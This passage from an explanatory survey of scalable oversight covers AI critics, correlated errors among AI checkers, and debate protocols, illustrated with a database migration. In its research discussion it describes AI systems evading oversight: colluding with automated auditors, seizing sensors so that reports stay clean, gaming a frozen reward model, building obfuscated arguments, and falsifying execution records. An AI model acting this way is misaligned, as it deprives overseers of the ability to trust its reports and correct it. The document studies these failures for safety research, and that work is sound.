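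Splitting the text into passages caused some errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized the request as a marriage proposal. A rater who saw only that passage could easily have approved the summary. Wu and colleagues also worry about missing themes that build up through small details, each too minor to include in a chapter summary. The exposed customer file is a similar problem, since one agent's export and another's download looked harmless separately.

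The tree of summaries did help with auditing, because a reader who doubted a fact in the final summary could trace it back to the original text.

Another group at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), trained models to write criticisms. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, they asked people to find flaws in short summaries, with or without eight criticisms written by a model. People with help found about 50% more flaws. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that their human author had planted to mislead the reader. People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help, compared with 27% without. The criticisms they accepted were about as likely to be valid as those they wrote alone, so the gain didn't come from accepting everything the model suggested.

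Saunders and colleagues also found signs that a model could often tell that an answer was flawed without being able to explain why, and this did not clearly improve in larger models. This is a serious limitation for an overseer, who needs a specific claim to check.

By 2024, OpenAI was using reward modelling to train ChatGPT, and its paid raters were missing errors in the answers they judged. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic, CriticGPT, to help the raters. Contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and described each one, so the researchers knew what a good critique should contain. CriticGPT caught far more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the same kind of code, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each example. On code with naturally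 occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's comments to human ones in 63% of cases.

They also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, second raters who read the critique substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24% of cases. Second raters without critiques did so for only 6% of such answers.

But the critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, and versions that invented more bugs tended to catch more real ones. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. The tests used short pieces of code, and McAleese and colleagues did not study faults spread over many lines or several files. They call critique only the first step of recursive reward modelling and say they don't know when a second would be needed.

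*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) examines a possible form of such a second step by testing whether judging a critique is easier than writing one, and whether judging a critique of a critique is easier still. Experiments with people judging people, people judging AI and AI judging AI all gave some support to the idea.

### What happens when the helper is wrong

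The studies from 2022 and 2024 mostly tested whether people find more flaws with AI help. More recent experiments have examined how people respond when the AI makes a mistake, and the results are worse.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers showed people two answers from an AI model on 122 questions where human judgement was most needed. When the model was right, seeing its answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points. When the model was wrong, the gain was small and not statistically significant, and 61% of participants adopted the wrong suggestion.

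*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) reports a much larger study, with 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions about overseeing AI, such as whether a model was lying or an agent's plan was unsafe. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the human verdict.

Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of help. In one, Anthropic's model Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, Google's model Gemini broke the question into smaller parts, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The second method resembles how Leike and colleagues envisioned dividing up an evaluation.

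| | Without help | Three candidate answers (Sonnet) | Smaller parts (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| On questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| On questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |
| On detailed unsafe plans | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

People corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes but did better on questions the model had answered correctly, so overall accuracy barely changed. A company that tracked only overall accuracy would not notice that its reviewers had become much less useful as a check on the AI.

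These comparisons don't prove that the help caused the difference, because Shi and colleagues did not design them to test causation. The helpers also offered answers, while the critics from 2022 and 2024 pointed to flaws, and a person may find it easier to reject a mistaken criticism than a plausible wrong answer. Gemini often left little for people to do, and on one set of questions it had already filled in 96% of the smaller parts. The study undermines the hope that any capable helper makes a human evaluator more reliable, but it doesn't overturn the earlier finding that critics help people find flaws.

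On 12.7% of all the questions, people without help were right and Sonnet was wrong, so anyone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78% of the time. Nobody has found a good way to know which to believe. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of questions, models and confidence measures, and even the best selection rule for each did slightly worse on average than relying on the better of the two.

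### Specialists who can each judge one field

Some work is hard to check because it needs more expertise than any one person has. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can confidently rule out a heart problem. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use such judgements to measure how often an AI system is right, even when nobody can supply the correct answers.

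The researchers' method works for multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to a different field. For each question, they pick one specialist at random and ask whether the option from that person's field is correct. If the specialist says yes, they have the true answer; if not, they rule out that option and check whether the AI system chose it.

A system can avoid the ruled-out option and still be wrong, so the raw score overstates its accuracy. Suppose there are *K* options and the system avoids the ruled-out one in a fraction *q* of cases. Yin and colleagues show that its true accuracy is, on average, (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2). With four options and a *q* of 90%, the system is right about 70% of the time.

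Each "no" carries less information than a true answer, so the method needs more of them. For a system with accuracy *A*, it takes 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* "no" answers to replace one true answer, which is almost four in the example. The method can still be worthwhile where specialists can easily rule out some answers but nobody can answer the whole question. Yin and colleagues tested it on medical and financial questions and also used the resulting scores to improve an AI system.

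The head of operations could also use specialists, but the formula would not apply to her case. It assumes that exactly one option is right, whereas a database move can fail on both privacy and data quality. The method also estimates how often a system errs without identifying the particular errors, so, like a random sample, it would be good at revealing a common fault but poor at finding action 6,214. A privacy lawyer who reads the plan and points out a step that isn't allowed is more useful to her than an accurate error rate.

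### A hundred checks that must all be right

Dividing an evaluation into small parts gives errors more places to occur. Suppose a sound verdict on a large job requires 100 judgements to be correct, and each is 99% reliable. If their errors are independent, the chance of a sound verdict is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To raise that chance to 95%, each judgement could be wrong only about once in 1,950 times.

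Leike and colleagues ask whether small mistakes by one generation of helpers lead to larger mistakes in the next, but leave the question open. They say that if trainers could keep errors from growing, one could argue step by step that the whole chain is sound, as in a proof by induction. The book summaries suggest that errors do build up without special measures to prevent it.

One reply is that few verdicts need every judgement to be right. If a helper misjudges one rule for matching street names, the head of operations can still learn that all her customers' records arrived. Debate tries to rely on even fewer judgements by settling a question through a single disputed claim.

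Another reply is to check each claim more than once. Leike and colleagues propose using groups of helpers and training some to look for others' mistakes. Suppose three checkers judge each of the 100 claims and the majority decides. If they err independently, the chance that all 100 verdicts are right rises from 37% to 97%. But the benefit falls quickly if the checkers tend to make the same mistakes.

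| Share of each checker's errors that all three make together | Chance that all 100 majority verdicts are right |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| A tenth | 88% |
| Half | 60% |
| All | 37% |

If the judgements on the 100 different claims tend to fail on the same jobs, the chance of a completely sound verdict is higher than 37%, because the failures are concentrated in fewer jobs. But when a job does fail, many of its checks fail at once, and the overseer can't rely on one of them to reveal that the others have failed.

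AI checkers share errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds more similar mistakes among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. This suggests using a checker from a different company, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges from different providers shared errors about as much as judges from the same one. The studies measured different tasks in different ways, so both results could be right, but an overseer shouldn't assume that a second company's model gives her an independent opinion.

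### Evidence that fails together

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, develops the objection for one of the most demanding cases, in which AI agents do the research meant to show that the next AI model is safe. The paper argues that the result could be badly wrong even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

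In their example, an agent writes ten papers, each with some evidence that the next model isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. Ten independent pieces of evidence would be reassuring, but if they all rely on the same theory of how models behave and that theory is wrong, all ten fail. Each paper may state its own uncertainty accurately, but it is a mistake to add up their evidence as if it were independent.

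Bowkis and colleagues think that recursive reward modelling and debate have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain judgements that depend on one another. They also expect the remaining errors to be unusually hard to find, because training on human approval removes only the mistakes people notice. Agents also think differently from people, so they may make mistakes that no human reviewer would look for, such as giving a secret test a file name that reveals to the model that it is being tested.

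Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that some safety research is much easier to evaluate than the rest, because experiments or formal proofs show whether it worked. He suggests that agents could do a great deal of that research first, and people could use the results to help automate the harder, more conceptual kind. Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful about feedback from experience, since the first clear sign of an error might come after someone has deployed a dangerous model. The database move is an easier case because the head of operations can test the plan on a copy, compare the results and restore a backup, so she has several chances to catch an error in her helpers' reasoning before it does permanent damage.

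Bowkis and colleagues say that dividing up an evaluation still helps wherever the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but that nobody knows how often this holds for safety research. They propose having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture what it showed, so that people have less evidence to read and fewer hidden connections to worry about. A second agent would test the replacement by trying to predict the original findings from it. They also want one team to hide errors in a collection of papers and another, with AI help, to try to find them.

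Human reviewers offer some independence too. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, the errors of people working without help correlated less with a model's errors (0.41) than Sonnet's errors did with Gemini's (0.60). But once people saw the model's answers, they repeated more of its mistakes. So an overseer who wants an independent human opinion should ask for it before showing reviewers what the helper found.

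### When every audit reports success

Checks can also fail because the systems under audit learn what the auditors look for. Leike and colleagues describe a small-scale example from an Atari game. Researchers trained a reward model on the game, stopped updating it and used it to train a new agent. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its real score in the game collapsed, because it had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored highly. Leike and colleagues recommend continuing to collect human feedback during training, so that people can notice such behaviour and correct the reward model.

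That remedy needs someone who can see the real score. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, imagined what might happen if nobody could. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), machine-learning systems come to run factories, investment and defence. Their work soon becomes too complicated for people to judge, so people rely on results, such as whether their savings grow and whether customers like the products.

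At first the results mislead people in ordinary ways. An automated adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with the automated auditors who value its output, and reports an excellent quarter with no revenue. People respond sensibly by penalising systems for frauds discovered later, adding cameras and other sensors, and checking the auditors too. The systems learn to avoid anything that would eventually look suspicious, and for a long time life gets better.

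Machines now build and maintain the sensors, the communications and the auditors. They have learned to prevent reports of problems, which for years was almost the same as preventing the problems. When people investigate a factory, some AI auditors always tell them that everything is fine. Others, trained to be more suspicious, always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in terms a person would understand. Nobody can tell whether the factory makes ordinary goods or weapons without asking another machine. Eventually the machines take control of the sensors, so the reports stay perfect whatever happens to people.

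In this story, more layers of auditing don't help, because every layer has the same goal, the absence of bad reports. A hundred independent checkers would all pass the factory if each looked only at sensors the machines controlled. Christiano writes that the sensors got better only when people anticipated new problems and thought of new things to measure, which they did far too slowly to keep up.

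He didn't offer the story as his main forecast. Compared with what he expected, alignment is harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He puts the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. It takes about three years to go from a somewhat strange world to one that people no longer understand, and he thinks a much slower version would be significantly less frightening because people would have time to fix the problems.

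The overseer in the database example isn't in that position, because she can still check things the agents don't control. She can phone ten customers and ask whether their last order arrived, or have a colleague search for company files that anyone on the internet can open. Checks like these cover very little of the work, but an agent whose only goal was to keep its own reports clean couldn't easily influence them.

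## Debate as a way to find the one claim to check

When a helper reports no flaws, the overseer can't tell whether the work is sound or the helper missed something. Debate adds a second model and rewards it for finding what the first left out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method. Two models compete to convince a human *judge*, and one wins only if the other loses.

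Both models answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. In one example, the models are asked where to go on holiday, and one answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first model then switched from Alaska to Hawaii, it would lose, because Bali had already beaten Alaska.

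The judge follows this single line of argument and never hears about the beaches or the weather. The line is still evidence about everything the models left out, since a model with a stronger objection would have used it. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice can't judge an expert's moves but can count the score at the end to see who won.

Debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, models trained under these rules should end up arguing honestly, but only experiments can show whether it is true in a given setting. Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly for training. The judge's verdicts score the models during training, and a trained model can later answer without an opponent. An overseer could also use a debate to audit a job that agents have finished.

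### From 1,024 actions to one

Suppose the agents moved the northern customers in actions 5,201 to 6,224 of the database move, a total of 1,024. These include action 6,214, the deletion in which an agent entered "all" instead of "north". One model, the defender, claims that the agents carried out all 1,024 actions as the head of operations meant. The other, the challenger, denies it.

If the defender is wrong, at least one of the 1,024 actions is bad, and the challenger has to say whether there is one in the first 512 or the last 512. Suppose it picks the last 512. The defender maintains that those actions are all fine, so the challenger chooses again, between two sets of 256. After ten choices, a single action is left, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰.

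| Choice | Actions still in dispute | How many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,713–6,224 | 512 |
| 2 | 5,969–6,224 | 256 |
| 3 | 6,097–6,224 | 128 |
| 4 | 6,161–6,224 | 64 |
| 5 | 6,193–6,224 | 32 |
| 6 | 6,209–6,224 | 16 |
| 7 | 6,209–6,216 | 8 |
| 8 | 6,213–6,216 | 4 |
| 9 | 6,213–6,214 | 2 |
| 10 | 6,214 | 1 |

The head of operations now makes one leaf check. She opens entry 6,214, sees that the deletion covers every region, and rules for the challenger. At 30 seconds an entry, reading all 1,024 would have taken her eight and a half hours.

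If the agents had made no mistakes, every route through the halves would have ended at a sound action and the challenger would have lost. But a challenger that overlooked the deletion would also lead her to a sound action, and she would approve a bad job. She checks only one action herself, and for the other 1,023 she relies on the challenger to have looked for the worst one.

A challenger that has already found action 6,214 could name it directly. Halving is more useful for claims about totals, where no entry looks wrong on its own. Suppose the defender says that the agents copied 400,000 northern customer records, and the challenger says 399,700. The defender must give a count for each half of the actions, and the two counts must add up to 400,000. If the total is wrong, at least one of the counts is wrong too. The challenger names a wrong count, the defender splits that half again, and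 they continue until they disagree about how many records a single batch contained. The judge only has to check the sums and inspect that batch. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting the prime numbers below a very large number.

### What the PSPACE result means

To find the hardest questions that debate could settle in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. This is the usual theoretical standard for a practical algorithm.

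Without help, such a judge can answer the questions in the class P. If a model proposes an answer for the judge to check, the judge can also settle questions in NP, such as whether a round trip through every town on a map exists. An opponent's objection extends the range of questions the judge can settle, and so does each reply. These turns correspond to the alternating "there is" and "for every" that Leike and colleagues use to describe a plan and its weaknesses. If the number of statements can grow with the length of the question, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE.

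PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include playing perfectly in a version of Go with a limit on the number of moves, and running a simulation for a huge number of steps, as long as a description of its state stays short. Debate can handle such long computations because it takes only 60 halvings to narrow a billion billion steps down to one.

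The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and always play perfectly, and that the judge never misreads a statement or gets tired. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect trained models to reach all of PSPACE. The theorem does show that a judge much weaker than the debaters isn't necessarily an obstacle, but experiments are needed to find out whether people judge well enough.

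Halving also needs a process that doesn't involve chance. If each step is partly random, a dishonest defender can choose outcomes that are each plausible but almost impossible together, and the challenger will have no bad step to point to. This would affect a debate about what agents are going to do, because language models usually choose their outputs partly at random. After the agents finish, the debate can be about what they did, which the execution record has already fixed.

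### How little the judge has to read

The judge in the example reads ten choices and one entry. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how much a judge has to read in general. They counted bits, each a single yes or no, and looked for the smallest number that always lets her reach the right verdict.

If the answer depends on every bit of an *n*-bit input, the auditor has to read at least log₂ *n* of those bits. For 1,024 yes-or-no facts about actions, the minimum is 10 bits, and the halving method requires 11.

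Halving is less efficient for a long chain of calculations in which each uses the result of the one before. For such a chain, the defender writes down the result of every elementary step, and the challenger points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the step's number, its result and its two inputs. With *s* steps, she reads log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or 13 for 1,024 steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that reading a logarithmic number of bits is enough for every problem that efficient debates can settle. Letting the judge choose at random what to read would not help much.

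The paper concludes that an input of a million bits requires only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. This somewhat overstates its theorem, because the number of queries guaranteed to be enough grows with the length of the computation. For a trillion steps it is 43, which is still very few.

But bits are a poor measure of human effort. Entry 6,214 is a database command, and the head of operations has to understand what "all" does in that field. The result also assumes all-powerful debaters, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a human could read so little in debates between real language models.

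### When nobody can find the false part

So far, the challenger has always known which half to pick. In their 2020 report *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates about physics problems in which people played both the debaters and the judge. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this an *obfuscated argument*.

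Their simplest example uses a huge number called RSA-2048. A quick test proves that it is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but to say which, it would have to start factoring the number, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool a judge, because the two sides' arguments look so different.

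In a more confusing case, which the database move could produce, the defender falsely claims that none of the 1,024 actions exposed a customer's address. Checking one action might require tracing its output through every cache, backup and log it reached, and the challenger can't do that for all 1,024. The challenger has learned from thousands of other database moves to recognise when one has leaked data. It correctly concludes that this one did, but it doesn't know which action caused the leak.

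When the challenger has to choose a half, it can only guess. The chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, so debate is no longer any better at finding the bad action than opening one entry at random.

The judge can't solve this by believing every challenger that confidently reports a fault somewhere, because a dishonest challenger could report the same about a clean job. In both cases she sees a long list of plausible claims and conflicting reports from two models, one that every claim is true and the other that one is false. If she opens one entry, it will almost certainly be fine.

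Barnes and Christiano describe how to build such arguments. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim implies the answer, then finds support for the claim in the same way. After many rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false premises to make a false answer easy to defend. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this method worked for all the physics questions they had studied. Honest arguments were often long and fragile too, and a judge frequently had to be at least 99% confident about a final claim to favour the honest side.

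They conclude that people can trust a debate only if a random search would have found a flaw if the argument were wrong. This requires the argument to be either small compared with the computing used in training or robust enough to be right unless it contains many flaws. In complexity theory terms, this shrinks the set of problems that debate between realistic models can solve from PSPACE to MA, roughly the class of problems whose whole argument the debaters could write out.

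### Doubly-efficient debate

One repair is to make the defender write out every step of its argument in a form that a person could check, as in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). The challenger reads all the steps and names a faulty one, and the judge checks only that step.

For the northern customers, the defender would have to show where each action's output went and who could read it. The challenger no longer has to trace this itself and can find any false statement or gap by reading the argument from start to finish.

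The honest debater needs only slightly more computing than it takes to work through the argument once, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. The method is called "doubly" efficient because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge.

Debate covers questions for which a person with enough patience could have checked the entire argument. This excludes answers that a model reaches through learned patterns it can't spell out, like the challenger's sense that there was a leak. Writing out the argument can also take a lot of work. For a port like Bun's, the defender would have to document how and why every piece of a million lines of code works.

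Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the method to uncertain judgements, where people may disagree. In their example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out one study because of a clear flaw in its methods. The model must state how likely a person is to agree about the flaw, say 75%. If the challenger objects, several people judge the study, and the defender wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

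Small errors in these percentages could add up over a long argument, so the guarantee holds only if a small change in every judgement's probability changes the final verdict's probability by at most *K* times as much. The number of human judgements grows with *K*², so the method saves work only when *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps. For 1,024 steps, *K* must be well below 32.

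A constant number of judgements can still be large. With the constants in the published protocol, a dispute about one uncertain step would take about 20 million human judgements, even when *K* = 1. Those constants are there to make the proof work, and a practical version would have to accept much rougher estimates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open what happens if the judge is consistently wrong about some kinds of step.

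### Prover-estimator debate

Writing everything down gives up the main advantage of debate, which was that it explored only a small part of a large argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues try to keep this advantage in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2026, first appeared June 2025). The challenger only estimates how likely each part is to be true, instead of having to find the false part, and the defender has to find a mistake in the estimates.

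Suppose again that one of the 1,024 actions exposed an address and neither model knows which. The defender splits its claim into two halves, and the challenger gives each half a 50% chance of containing the fault. The defender chooses a half and says whether that estimate is too high or too low. It then splits that half in two, and the challenger gives each quarter a 25% chance. After ten rounds, one action is left, and the challenger gives it a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the faulty one. The judge checks the action and finds nothing wrong, so the challenger's last estimate was off by only about 0.1 percentage points. The defender earns points in proportion to the errors it exposes in the challenger's estimates, so it gains almost nothing by hiding the fault.

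But a dishonest challenger could give the same estimates for a job with no faults. An honest defender would then also find an error of only about 0.1 points at the end. To prevent this, the protocol needs arguments that aren't too sensitive to any one part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this condition *stability* and measure it with a number, ρ. If each part's truth value changes with probability at most ε, the overall verdict may change with probability at most ρε.

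Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. To overturn the claim, someone would have to discredit a quarter of the supporting studies. If that quarter is chosen at random, each supporting study changes with probability ¼ and the verdict always changes, so ρ is 4. The claim that all 1,024 actions were as intended fails if even one was not. Changing one action at random affects each with probability 1/1,024 and always changes the verdict, so ρ is 1,024. For simple claims like these, ρ is the number of parts the defender says are true, divided by the number that would have to be false to overturn the claim.

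| Claim | Parts said to be true | False parts that overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 actions were as meant | 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 |
| At most 10 of the 1,024 actions were faulty | 1,024 | 11 | 93 |
| Most of 99 studies support the drug, and 50 do | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Most of 99 studies support the drug, and 66 do | 66 | 17 | 4 |

Prover-estimator debate therefore suits claims that rest on a large body of evidence, as many scientific and legal claims do. The defender must also be able to answer every part it puts forward. If the only argument it can find is unstable, the protocol rejects the claim even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, because the protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the argument is unstable. For a change to a program, they suggest the defender could supply enough tests that they are convincing together,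 even if the challenger doubts each one.

The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. It also assumes that the defender commits to a strategy first and that training then finds the challenger's best response. The challenger needs somewhat more computing than the defender, and the bound on how much more rises steeply with the number of parts the defender splits a claim into at each step. Splitting into ten parts instead of two raises the bound about 84 million times, so the defender has to split claims into only a few parts at a time.

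The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version contains the correction. The three also worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol.

### The instance-optimal protocol

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets the challenger search at random but forbids arguments in which a random search would be hopeless. The defender splits its claim into parts and says whether each is true. The challenger then calculates ρ. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the defender loses immediately. Otherwise the challenger draws one part at random, with better odds for parts that matter more to the verdict, and the defender must split that part in turn. After a set number of rounds, a person checks the remaining part.

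The challenger doesn't need to know which part is false, so a dishonest defender gains nothing by hiding which one is. If the claim is false, each draw lands on a false part with a probability of at least 1/ρ. If the claim is that 66 of 99 studies support the drug, this probability is about one in four. Over *d* rounds, the chance of ending at a false part is at least 1/ρᵈ. Repeating the debate enough times makes it very likely that the defender gets caught.

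Li and colleagues' protocol covers the same problems as prover-estimator debate but gives a stronger guarantee. The guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues call the protocol instance-optimal because they prove that no protocol can do much better on a given problem if it can only ask for human judgements and has no access to how people arrive at them. They assume that everyone has agreed beforehand how the truth of the parts determines the truth of the whole.

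The proof gives a discouraging result for the claim that all 1,024 actions were as meant. Splitting the actions in half gives a ρ of 2 in each of ten rounds, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so one debate would catch a single bad action with a probability of 1 in 1,024. A 95% chance of catching it would take about 3,070 debates. Each debate ends in one leaf check, so this would take about three times as many checks as there are actions.

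However, the number of checks in the proof includes the challenger's as well as the person's. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate can reduce the human's share to a single check if the challenger checks everything else. A model can easily read 1,024 or even 10,000 entries. The protocol from 2023 is therefore the most promising of the three for an ordinary job with a good execution record, as long as each action's justification is short. The limit becomes serious when the justifications are too long for any model to read.

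An overseer can also make a claim easier to check by tolerating some errors. If the head of operations can tolerate ten faulty actions, ρ falls from 1,024 to 93, and about 280 random checks give her a 95% chance of catching a defender that has exceeded the limit. She might accept this for misspelt street names but not for deletions. In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar division, with software verifying formal proofs of claims that depend on every step and debate used for claims that rest on less precise evidence.

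### What a debate about executed actions still needs

A debate the next morning would find action 6,214, but the records would already be gone. The head of operations could hold the debate before the agents start, but it could then examine only the plan, which didn't contain the faulty entry. Irving and colleagues say that training an agent that acts in the world takes one debate per action, since the agent can choose each action only after taking the previous one. The database move would therefore take 10,000 debates. Irving and colleagues propose training a model to predict the human's verdicts and letting it judge most debates.

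Debate also needs evidence that the debaters can't falsify. Irving and colleagues compare debate without it to arguing over how a coin landed when nobody reveals the coin. In the theory of doubly-efficient debate, the judge can consult sensor readings and the outputs of other software as well as human opinion, but the proofs take all of these as given. If the deleting agent wrote "north" in the execution record while sending "all" to the database, the head of operations would find entry 6,214 in order and rule for the defender. The database's log would be better evidence, because the agent doesn't write it.

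The prover-estimator paper includes an example in which two models argue about a complicated change to a program until they disagree only about which version of a library the company is running. A person can look that up without understanding the change.

The record also has to be complete, because repeated halving can't lead to an action that nobody recorded. Some entries make sense only alongside others. To decide whether an agent deleted records too early, the judge needs to know whether the comparison had finished and whether its result had reached the agent. The leaf then has to include the earlier events that could have influenced the deletion, which Bollig's vector clocks would identify.

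Finally, the judge has to be able to say what she meant. This is easy in some cases, since she certainly didn't mean to delete every region. It is harder if the debate ends at the entry where an agent made the customer file readable to anyone with the link. The defender replies that the link was long and random, that the file was gone after forty minutes, and that exporting it was the only way to finish by morning. She never typed a rule about privacy, so her verdict may depend on how well the defender argues. If it does, it is weak evidence of whether the agents did what she wanted.

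In their experiments, Barnes and Christiano found that it is often unclear whether a statement counts as true, so they had judges decide which of two answers was better. Some debaters used a vague word and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, the rules for AI debaters require saving a copy of the model when it makes a statement, so that its opponent can question the copy later. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't adapt its answer.

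That would hold the defender to one meaning of "private", but it can't determine what the head of operations meant by "move our customer records to the new database". She could clarify much of that before the agents start by ruling that no customer file may be readable from outside the company, that no agent may delete a region before the comparison has passed, and that up to 1% of street names may contain errors.

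## How well people and models judge debates

Every debate protocol ends with a judge's decision, and the proofs depend on the assumption that the judge decides well. Researchers test this assumption by counting how often the judge picks the right answer to questions whose answers they already know.

The count alone doesn't show whether debate helped, since the judge might have done as well with a single adviser. Researchers therefore usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael calls consultancy a stand-in for ordinary training on human feedback, where a person rates a model's answer without hearing from an opponent. His consultants had an even chance of arguing for the wrong answer, so a judge who always believed them would be right half the time.

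In an early experiment, two models argued about a science-fiction story that the judge couldn't read (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*). Debate helped, and people judged better than models did. A later study found that training the debaters to win could make judges more accurate (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*). But when judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate did little better than letting the judge answer alone (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024, *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*). Debate may have helped earlier mainly by giving judges facts from a text they couldn't read.

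### People who start with the wrong belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tested human judges without hiding a text from them. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well. In one pair, the United States either banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research into them and decided they weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. The judges were members of the public, and the researchers told them not to look anything up.

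Someone who already knows the answer will be right whatever the debaters write. To control for this, the researchers first asked each person a general question, such as whether anyone had ever developed supersonic aircraft. The person then chose between the two specific statements, gave a confidence score from 0 to 100, read the debate and chose again. The researchers dropped some responses at random where necessary, so that roughly half the people in each condition began with the right general belief. This let them count the people a debate misled as well as those it corrected.

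| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence before | 58 | 57 |
| Average confidence after | 68 | 73 |

The study had 507 participants, but the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from only 92 of them. Of those 92, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and 4 switched the other way. If people were equally likely to switch in either direction, a split at least this uneven would happen about 0.3% of the time. Correcting for the study's other tests raises that to 2.8%, which is still below the usual 5% threshold. People who started out wrong were also more likely to switch (35% of 54) than people who started out right (11% of 38), so debate didn't correct more people simply because more of them started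 out wrong.

Still, 57.6% is a low score on a question with two possible answers. With 92 people, the 95% confidence interval is about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. People who began with the wrong general belief improved from 20% to 44%, but 44% is still worse than guessing.

Two other groups in the study also read debates alone before discussing them with others. One group of 127 people improved from 52.0% to 63.0%, and another of 105 from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither change was significant on its own. The three groups combined, with 324 people, improved from 48.5% to 58.6%. This ten-point gain is smaller than the headline figure but more reliable, and the final score is clearly better than guessing.

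The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker. The 92 debate readers gained 19 points more than the consultancy group, with a rough 95% interval of 2 to 36 points. With all 324 debate readers included, the difference falls to about 13 points and the interval includes zero. Worryingly, consultancy made people much more confident without making them more accurate. A single persuasive helper could have the same effect on the head of operations.

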